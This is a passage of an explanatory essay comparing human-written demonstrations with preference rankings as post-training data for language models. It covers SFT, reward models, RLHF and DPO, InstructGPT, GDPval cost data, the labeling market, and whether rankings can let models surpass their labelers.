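# Written demonstrations and preference rankings as training data for open-ended instructions

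## Demonstrations, rankings and open-ended tasks

People can teach a language model to follow instructions by writing good answers for it to imitate, or by comparing answers that models have written and marking the better ones. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT usually pay for both. The two kinds of data differ in cost and in the information they carry, and these differences matter most for requests with many good answers, such as requests for advice or stories.

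### From continuing text to answering

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

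Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities, so that the tokens that came next in the text receive high probability. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the program produces an answer by drawing further tokens one at a time.

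A base model is trained to continue text, so its output may not answer the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt that asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. Instead of the story, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which would be a likely continuation on a page of writing exercises. Written answers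 and rankings are two kinds of data used in post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Tasks with many good answers

Some prompts have an answer that a person or a program can check. For example, the answer to "Which disease did the first vaccine protect against?" is smallpox. Mathematics problems with a known result and programming tasks with tests can also be checked. For these, developers now often have a program check the model's answers and train the model on the outcome. Lambert lists this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest part of post-training.

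The prompt "Explain how vaccines work" has no single correct answer, because different people who type it need different things. A ten-year-old needs a few sentences and probably a comparison, such as the body's defenders learning to recognize a germ from a harmless piece of it. A worried parent wants to know the mechanism too, but also what is in the injection and whether a fever afterwards is a bad sign. A nursing student needs to learn about antigens, B cells and T cells, immune memory, and the difference between a weakened live virus and an mRNA vaccine. All three answers can be correct, but each would serve the other two readers badly, and the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking. Even for a known reader, a good answer could open with the history of smallpox or with the immune system, and could run to one paragraph or six.

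A task of this kind is open-ended, meaning that it has many acceptable answers that differ in content, structure or style. Some answers are still wrong. An explanation in which vaccines kill viruses already in the blood is wrong for the child, the parent and the student. A developer can capture some of what makes an answer right or wrong in a rubric, a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score an answer to one prompt. But a list of facts is not enough to determine which explanation is best.

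Such requests are common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 37,426 queries that people had put to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to sort them by whether they allow one valid response or several. This gave 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones, about three to one. Of the open-ended queries, 58.0% involved creative writing and 23.6% asked for an explanation of a concept, as the vaccine prompt does (one query can fall into several categories). The ratio is only a rough guide to what people ask chatbots in general, because Jiang and colleagues limited the sample to English queries of 15 to 200 characters, which leaves out anyone who pastes in a document or a long piece of code, and reworded the ambiguous ones.

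### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes to a prompt so that a model can imitate it. Labeler is the usual word for anyone, generalist or expert, whom a developer pays to write answers or to judge them, for example by ranking. A reference answer is a written answer used as the standard for training or scoring other answers, and demonstrations are the most common kind.

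Training on demonstrations continues the pretraining procedure with different text. The developer takes the pretrained model, feeds it prompts with their demonstrations, and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of each demonstration become more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its demonstration with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, then SFT minimizes the loss

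$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $D$. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest contributions come from places where the labeler wrote something that the model did not expect. If the labeler has answered the vaccine prompt with the parent in mind, the loss depends on the model's probabilities for the words of that answer, in that order. An equally good answer for the nursing student does not enter the calculation unless someone writes it as well.

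### Rankings and reward models

To produce a ranking, a labeler reads a prompt and two or more candidate answers, usually from models, and orders them from best to worst without writing an answer. A ranking of two candidates is a comparison. Developers could instead ask for a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried this early on in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks.

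An order has to become a number before a training algorithm can use it. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of a labeler preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

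The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores until their labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. In this model, an answer to a given prompt has the same score for every reader.

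A reward model is a language model that developers have refitted to produce such scores. They remove its last layer, which computes the probabilities of the next token, and put in one that outputs a single number. Then they train it to make the labelers' choices probable. With $y_w$ for the answer that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

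A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the peculiarities of its training data) after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all comparisons from one prompt together.

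### Two ways to train on rankings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the labelers. The model in training, for which the technical word is the policy, writes an answer to a prompt; the reward model scores it; and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This cycle can run hundreds of thousands of times without a labeler. The quantity to maximize is

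$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards texts unlike any that the labelers ranked, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep texts coherent and on topic, and asked labelers to judge only style.

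Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any scoring function $r$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss leaves a loss in terms of the policy alone:

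$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. On summaries of Reddit posts, human judges preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

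RLHF and DPO are both called preference training. Unlike SFT, they use labelers' judgments of whole answers, which also show the model what to avoid. Demonstrations do not provide this signal. Lambert credits SFT with teaching the question-and-answer format and preference training with teaching most of the style, and argues that preference training generalizes better to new kinds of request.

The source of the answers that labelers rank also matters. On-policy data are rankings of answers from the model being trained or a closely related model. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model using a reward model that they kept retraining on new answers, and another using a reward model trained only on answers from the original model. Labelers preferred the first model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but had no clear preference for simple changes of style.

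In one recent case, outlined by Lambert, the Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 on about a million SFT examples, mostly text from other models, then about a million on-policy preference pairs, and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

### The InstructGPT experiment

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, made the combination of demonstrations and rankings standard. Researchers had already trained game-playing programs on human comparisons in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019. Their labelers picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 86% when it was vivid description. But a summarization model trained on 60,000 choices learned mainly to copy whole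 sentences from the source, possibly because labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues refined the procedure in later work on summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues applied it to whatever OpenAI's customers were asking for. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, most of them from the fine-tuned models, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Last came PPO against that reward model. The training sets had these sizes:

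| Stage | Prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | An order of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The dataset of roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts is less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from some instructions by swapping the sample cases in the prompt. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Explaining vaccines to a nursing student would take more than that.

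The requests were largely open-ended. Generation, such as writing stories, advertisements and emails, made up 45.6% of the prompts for the reward model, and brainstorming made up 11.2%, for a total of about 57%. Classification and question answering, which more often have a checkable answer, made up about 18%.

In the main test, labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. In 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points), they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model of the same size with SFT alone. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, although labelers disagree on many individual cases.

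The 73% measures what rankings add to demonstrations, because the researchers had already fine-tuned InstructGPT on the demonstrations before they applied PPO. It therefore doesn't show that rankings work better than demonstrations. Using rankings also added a great deal of data, with 33,207 further prompts that had at least six comparisons each (fewer where labelers declared ties), and then the prompts for PPO. Training compute rose from 4.9 to 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelvefold.

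The source of the prompts gives InstructGPT a further advantage. Labelers wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts, whereas four in five of the ranked prompts and all of the PPO prompts came from customers, as did the test prompts. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more prompts like those in the test. Some unknown part of its lead may come from this rather than from the use of rankings.

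The rankings also influenced the SFT model, because the researchers chose its final version using scores from the reward model, which was trained on the rankings. They trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, well past the point where its loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen, because the extra passes raised both those scores and human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues did not train the model they would have needed to compare the two kinds of data directly, one for which the labelers spent their ranking hours writing more demonstrations for customers' prompts.

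## What it costs to write an answer and to rank several

To run the comparison that Ouyang and colleagues left out, a researcher would need to know how many demonstrations the money spent on a given number of ranking hours would buy, but few cost figures are public. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert counts the collection of human preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. The public figures for one written answer range from under a dollar to several hundred dollars.

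### The work behind each kind of data

Suppose a developer wants a demonstration for the prompt "Explain how vaccines work", with a nursing student as the reader. The first cost is finding someone who understands immune memory and can explain it. This person works out what the student needs, drafts the explanation and checks the facts, for instance which common vaccines contain a weakened live virus. A second person reviews the draft, and the writer revises it. With $w$ for hourly pay and $t$ for hours, one demonstration costs roughly

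$$C_{\text{write}} = \frac{F}{n} + w\,\big(t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{draft}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{revise}}\big) + C_{\text{review}}$$

where $F$ is the cost of recruiting and training the writer and $n$ is the number of answers that the writer goes on to produce. Recruitment adds little to each answer from a generalist who writes hundreds, and a lot to each answer from an immunologist who writes five.

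For a ranking of $K$ candidate answers, the corresponding sum is

$$C_{\text{rank}} = \frac{F}{n} + w\,\big(t_{\text{understand}} + K\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{verify}}) + t_{\text{decide}}\big) + K\,c_{\text{model}}$$

where $c_{\text{model}}$ is the cost of generating one candidate. The labeler still has to understand the request. Reading replaces drafting, and most of the saving comes from this. But reading and verifying recur for every candidate, because each may contain errors of its own. Deciding is quick if one explanation claims that vaccines kill viruses already in the blood. It is slow if one good explanation opens with smallpox and another with the immune system. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once offered him for comparison, and they are so close in content that he uses them to illustrate how noisy such data can be.

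Ranking also requires a running model, whereas writing an answer requires only the prompt. In a multi-turn conversation, the labeler's preferred answer usually becomes part of the next prompt, so the model has to respond while the labeler waits.

### GDPval: seven hours to produce, nearly two to compare

The best measurements of writing and comparing answers on the same tasks come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI built this dataset to evaluate models by comparing their output with the work of professionals, not to train them. But some experts answered requests and others compared answers, which are the same two kinds of work that developers pay for in training.

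The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, editors and mechanical engineers. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or slides. OpenAI required the experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten contributed tasks to the full set.

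Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist first checked that it met the project's requirements. Next, someone from the occupation judged whether the task was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. A third reviewer sent comments back to the expert until the task was good enough. Models also screened the submissions for errors and omissions, but the experts could ignore the models' comments.

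For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and two or more deliverables, with no indication of who or what had made them. They ranked the deliverables and wrote detailed justifications. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

The appendix has more exact figures for these 220 tasks. Producing a deliverable took 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Assessing one took 109 minutes and cost $86, counting only each expert's first grading of a task, when the request and files were new to them. Production took 3.7 times as long as assessment and cost 4.2 times as much.

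These ratios compare production times that the experts reported themselves, and other professionals checked, with grading times recorded by software. The costs use the median wage for each occupation, roughly $50 an hour, which Patwardhan and colleagues say probably understates what such experienced people charge. Production times also vary widely. A separate table in the appendix gives a mean of 9.49 hours, which does not match the 404 minutes, and a median of 5 hours, with a cost of $175. The longest task took 100 hours. A few very long tasks pull the mean up, so the ratio for a typical task may be lower than 3.7.

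The $361 also leaves out review of the expert's work. If each of the five reviews had taken as long as a grading, they would have taken nine hours in total, longer than the work itself. Many were probably shorter, since the first reviewer checked only whether the task followed the rules. Even so, a polished demonstration can cost far more than the writer's hours alone.

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half an agreement. Partly for this reason, one expert's verdict is weak evidence, and OpenAI had three experts grade each model output for its main results. Three first gradings at $86 each come to $258, which is 71% of the cost of producing the deliverable. A developer who wants a dependable label on this kind of work therefore saves much less by using comparisons than the single-grader ratio suggests.

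### Short tasks

For short tasks, a written demonstration and a comparison cost nearly the same. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites two published prices for human work. A 2021 paper on benchmarks for language processing gives $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration, and a 2024 paper that used Google Cloud's annotation service gives $0.67 per comparison. *Balancing the Budget* describes the ratio of demonstration to comparison prices as between 2:1 and 1:1, but dividing the figures gives about 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. At the low end of that range, the comparison costs more than the demonstration. The two prices come from different projects and are several years old, so they are useful only as an order of magnitude.

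Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o produce both kinds of data for school mathematics problems, at the prices of February 2025.

| Work | Written answer | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, time (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 3.7 |
| Professional tasks, cost (Patwardhan and colleagues) | $361 | $86 | 4.2 |
| Short tasks, human labelers (Raghavendra and colleagues) | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 | 0.75–1.5 |
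| School mathematics, GPT-4o (Raghavendra and colleagues) | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |

### What moves the ratio

Suppose a nurse who writes the vaccine explanation spends 2 minutes reading the prompt, 40 drafting, 15 checking facts and 8 revising, or 65 minutes in total. Comparing two explanations of the same length might take 2 minutes for the prompt, 3 to read each answer, 6 to verify each and 2 to decide. The total is 22 minutes, about a third of the writing time. Ranking seven explanations would take 67 minutes, slightly longer than writing one, but would yield many more pairs. If the nurse skips verification when comparing two answers, the comparison takes only 10 minutes, and writing takes 6.5 times as long.

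People read much faster than they write, so the difference in time between writing an answer and ranking several depends on how long the answers are. When answers are one sentence long, the writer and the judge both spend most of their time on the prompt, so writing and ranking take about the same time. As answers get longer, the writer's time grows faster than the judge's, unless the judge has to verify every paragraph.

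Expertise raises the cost of both writing and ranking answers, but it changes the ratio between those costs only if someone paid less can do the ranking. In GDPval the graders came from the same occupations as the writers, so pay barely affects the ratio. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI systems, advertised up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for generalists. If a psychiatrist writes the answers and a generalist ranks them at those rates, pay alone multiplies the ratio by seven. This can work when the generalist is judging which answer is clearer or kinder, but to judge which one gives a safe dose, they have to rely on something other than medical knowledge, much as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have relied on copied sentences.

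The amount of checking probably affects cost most when the work is difficult. To compare two legal memos with twenty citations each, a careful lawyer has to look up forty citations and may repeat much of the research that went into writing one. But if the only open question is whether a story stays under 300 words, a program can judge it for almost nothing. A low price for comparisons on a difficult subject is therefore a reason to ask whether anyone checked the facts.

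### Why rankings go stale

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only a prompt and a written answer, so a demonstration such as a nurse's explanation can train this year's model, next year's and a competitor's. Rankings are harder to reuse because they compare answers from a particular model at a particular stage of training.

Suppose the current model often writes that vaccines kill viruses already in the blood. Labelers rank those answers low, and after preference training the mistake becomes rare. The new model's most common fault is length, with correct explanations that run to twelve paragraphs. The old rankings contain few pairs of correct answers that differ mainly in length, so a reward model trained on them has little basis for scoring the new model's answers. DPO on the old pairs would mostly lower the probability of a mistake that is already rare. The developer has to generate new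 candidates and pay labelers again to correct the new fault.

Lambert reports research in which on-policy data worked better for RLHF than popular public datasets that pool answers from many models. But he also says the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and he infers it partly from the several rounds of training used for Llama 2 and early versions of Claude. The need probably varies by task, as Ziegler and colleagues' results for summaries and for style suggest.

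A comparison that costs less than a demonstration may not save money if it goes out of date sooner. If a demonstration costs $40 and is used to train four successive models, it costs $10 per model, the same as a $10 comparison used for only one.

Demonstrations become outdated in a different way, when models begin to write better than the demonstrators. Fine-tuning a current assistant on InstructGPT's very short demonstrations would probably make its explanations shorter and worse, even if every sentence in those demonstrations is still true.

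### A typical contract for preference data

Rankings have to arrive while the model is in training, so buying them is partly a scheduling problem. In Lambert's account of the process from the buyer's side, the developer first has to find a vendor with available labelers, and vendors favor large budgets and well-known customers. Buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. For mathematics and programming, where demand is high, the buyer has to reserve labelers weeks ahead and cannot easily postpone the work if the model is late.

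A small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of these batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team without a working training pipeline may reach the last weeks with no improvement and still have to collect rankings of answers from models it has little confidence in. Meta reported 14 stages of collection for Llama 2.

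Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they didn't use in their final models. At $10 a comparison, $500,000 buys 50,000 comparisons. If the buyer discards a fifth of them, the price of each usable comparison rises to $12.50, excluding engineers' time. Lambert says buyers of written answers face less of this pressure because the answers do not depend on the state of the model.

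### The market in 2026

CBS News reports that Mercor's contractors earn $105 an hour on average. At that rate, the 404 minutes spent on an average GDPval deliverable would cost about $707 instead of $361, and the 109 minutes spent on a grading would cost about $191 instead of $86. Mercor's fee would be extra.

Developers now hire people from many fields, including litigators, doctors, air traffic controllers and improv actors, and much of the advertised work is judging output. CBS News describes a Hollywood screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing, which involves assessing the structure, characters and transitions in their work. The psychiatry job includes writing clinical scenarios and checking model output against medical evidence. Generalists review and annotate AI search results. bianet, a Turkish news site, describes contractors who write complex prompts,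 evaluate reasoning and grade output for quality and accuracy. Lambert similarly says that, besides preference data, developers mainly want people to write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

bianet reports that Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. That figure covers many kinds of work, so we can't tell from it how much developers spend on rankings or written answers.

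Hourly rates also don't cover all the time that people put in. One contractor told bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. She said the project also tripled its workforce, and her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks, while she spent unpaid time refreshing the screen. This is one anonymous account, but Scale AI, which runs similar platforms, agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle complaints that included unpaid time in queues. A tight time limit also makes a comparison cheaper by leaving less time for verification, and the buyer may not notice, because a hasty ranking looks the same as a careful one in the dataset.

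### Model-written answers and model judges

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his book, Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a model's preference costs under one cent. The saving on written answers is just as large. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, a million would cost $2,300, compared with $500,000 to $1 million at the old human price for short tasks.

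For *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five openly available models on the 220 professional tasks in GDPval's public set. The average computing cost was between $0.86 and $4.12 per deliverable, including failed attempts but excluding any expert's time to check the result. Checking took GDPval's graders nearly two hours, so a verified model-written deliverable costs far more than an unchecked one.

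Models have replaced people more in writing demonstrations than in ranking answers. Lambert says that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because strong models write better answers than most people can supply in quantity, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. In academic experiments, models' preferences work about as well as human ones for training. Leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, but they publish too little for outsiders to check whether it is.

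Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while model preferences have low noise and high bias. If labelers make independent mistakes, a developer can reduce the error by hiring more of them, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. But collecting more judgments from a model that consistently favors long answers won't remove that bias.

On GDPval, an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. It agreed with them less often on output from OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader could not assess reliably, such as those that required internet access to grade. In Zeinali and colleagues' study, a small Google model, Gemini 3.1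 Flash-Lite, agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) when asked only whether a model's deliverable was at least as good as the professional's. The sample is too small to show whether this rate differs from the 66% on GDPval.

Many developers therefore combine human and model feedback. Lambert describes researchers who send the difficult comparisons to people and most of the others to a model. He advises newcomers to start with model feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

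People can also use models to write demonstrations faster. Zeinali and colleagues compared experts who worked alone on the GDPval tasks with others who used Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Those with Claude took about 23% less time on a weighted average, including time spent waiting for it and correcting its output. Their work also seems to have been better, because GLM 5.2, the strongest of the five models in the study, matched or beat the Claude-assisted work only about half as often as the unaided work. However, different people did the two sets of tasks and Gemini judged the work, so some of the difference may come from who took part or from a model's bias toward model-assisted writing.

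## Whether people judge answers better than they write them

Developers collect rankings partly to save money and partly because they hope rankings can make a model write better than its labelers do. A nurse may write an accurate but dull explanation of how vaccines work, yet easily see that one of seven model-written drafts is clearer than hers. Ranking the drafts lets the model learn from the best one instead of from the explanation she would have written as a demonstration.

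### The argument and its origin

The argument needs four premises:

1. Training on demonstrations makes a model write like the labelers who supplied them.
2. Labelers can recognize answers that are better than any they would write.
3. The candidate answers include some of these better answers.
4. Training on the labelers' choices makes such answers more probable.

If all four hold, rankings can take a model past its labelers' own writing.

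Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made an early, general version of the claim that judging is easier than doing in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed to train a reward model on a user's feedback, then use it to train a program to act in any environment, such as a game or a web browser. Their plan assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where easier could mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. A user who gives demonstrations has to know roughly the best way to do the task, so a program that follows them will rarely do much better than a person. A user who judges only outcomes leaves the program free to find a method that nobody would have demonstrated. Their example is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in a game of Go, which no human would have recommended and which turned the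 game in AlphaGo's favor. Unlike a game of Go, though, an explanation of vaccines has no rules that decide whether it succeeded. Leike and colleagues based their assumption on intuition and warned that the plan might fail.

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that answers have a true quality on some scale, and that the quality of a model's candidates follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A labeler picks the best of $K$ candidates, and her impressions have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The answer she picks then has an average quality of

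$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve: 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.49 for nine. Say the nurse's own explanations average 6 out of 10, while the model's average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If she judges perfectly, her pick from two candidates averages 5.56, which is worse than her own writing, and her pick from four averages 6.03, slightly better. If her correlation with true quality is only 0.5, even her pick from nine averages 5.74. Preference training moves the model towards her picks, which raises $\mu$ for the next round, so several rounds may pass her writing where one would not. No number of rounds will do this if the candidates are all alike or if she cannot tell good from bad.

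### How far imitation can go

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer, including the bad ones, the same probability as the labelers do. If three labelers each write a third of the demonstrations, with quality 8, 6 and 3, a model that imitates them perfectly averages 5.7, which is worse than two of the three. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) also points out that the loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from harmless choices between synonyms.

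Their results fit this account. They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and labelers gave the top mark, 7 out of 7, to 20% of the model's summaries and 23% of the human ones. The quality of the examples also mattered in two other projects. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues put five poor reference summaries in a model's prompt as examples, and its average rating for faithfulness to the article fell from 0.97 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's researchers report in *Llama 2* (2023) that their results improved notably when they replaced millions of demonstrations from outside sources with a much smaller number of carefully made ones.

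A model can, however, write better answers than the ones it imitates. Stiennon and colleagues also tested T5, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on summaries of news articles, and found that its summaries were better than the ones it had been trained on. They sampled from it at low temperature, so it nearly always produced the most probable next token. Each of a careless labeler's odd choices is improbable, so sampling this way leaves many of them out. The news summaries were easy to beat, because they were poor and T5 copied a great deal from the articles.

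Demonstrations can also come from published books instead of paid labelers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 50 authors chosen by doctoral students of English literature, from Ernest Hemingway and Virginia Woolf to Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. After a model was fine-tuned on an author's books, expert readers came to prefer its writing to that of expert human writers. This seriously challenges the view that only rankings can make a model write better than the people a developer could hire. Although a novel isn't an answer to a prompt, training on it is still imitation of written text. The result doesn't show whether a model trained this way can write better than Woolf, since it was compared with the expert writers. A model may therefore be limited by the ability of whoever wrote its training text, and published books set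 that limit far above what most labelers could write, though few books contain good answers to a worried parent's questions.

### Summaries that beat their references

The best-known evidence that preference training can surpass human demonstrations comes from the same experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary labeled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers fine-tuned models on about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, then used nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries by labelers for RLHF. Labelers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large trained with SFT alone, the figure was only 43%.

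In one of the published examples, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about a trip to the beach. He writes that he has had a girlfriend before but that this will be his first ever date, and that he is "a bit scared". In his own TL;DR, he calls it a first date after three years in a relationship and says he is terrified. The preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters produced a summary in which he is going on his first ever date, will cycle to the beach, feels nervous and excited, and wants tips on what to do and bring. Readers can see that the model's summary matches the post better, whether or not they are good at writing summaries themselves.

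The preference-trained models' advantage came partly from writing longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference for these models over the reference summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

A more basic weakness of the comparison as a test of the argument is that the labelers did not write the references. Reddit users wrote them, without pay, below posts that readers could scroll up to. The labelers judged how well a summary would convey the post to someone who could not see it, a standard the Reddit users were never given. The experiment therefore shows that training on rankings made the model's summaries better than its demonstrations, but not whether they were also better than what the labelers would have written with the same instructions and pay.

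### Hiring better writers

Zhang and colleagues came close to making this missing comparison for news summaries. The two standard news datasets use reference summaries that weren't written for that purpose. One uses the bullet-point highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail print with their articles, and the other, XSUM, uses the bold sentences at the top of BBC articles. Crowdworkers gave the XSUM references an average of 0.37 for faithfulness, far below the scores of most models. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that their labelers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to its reference.

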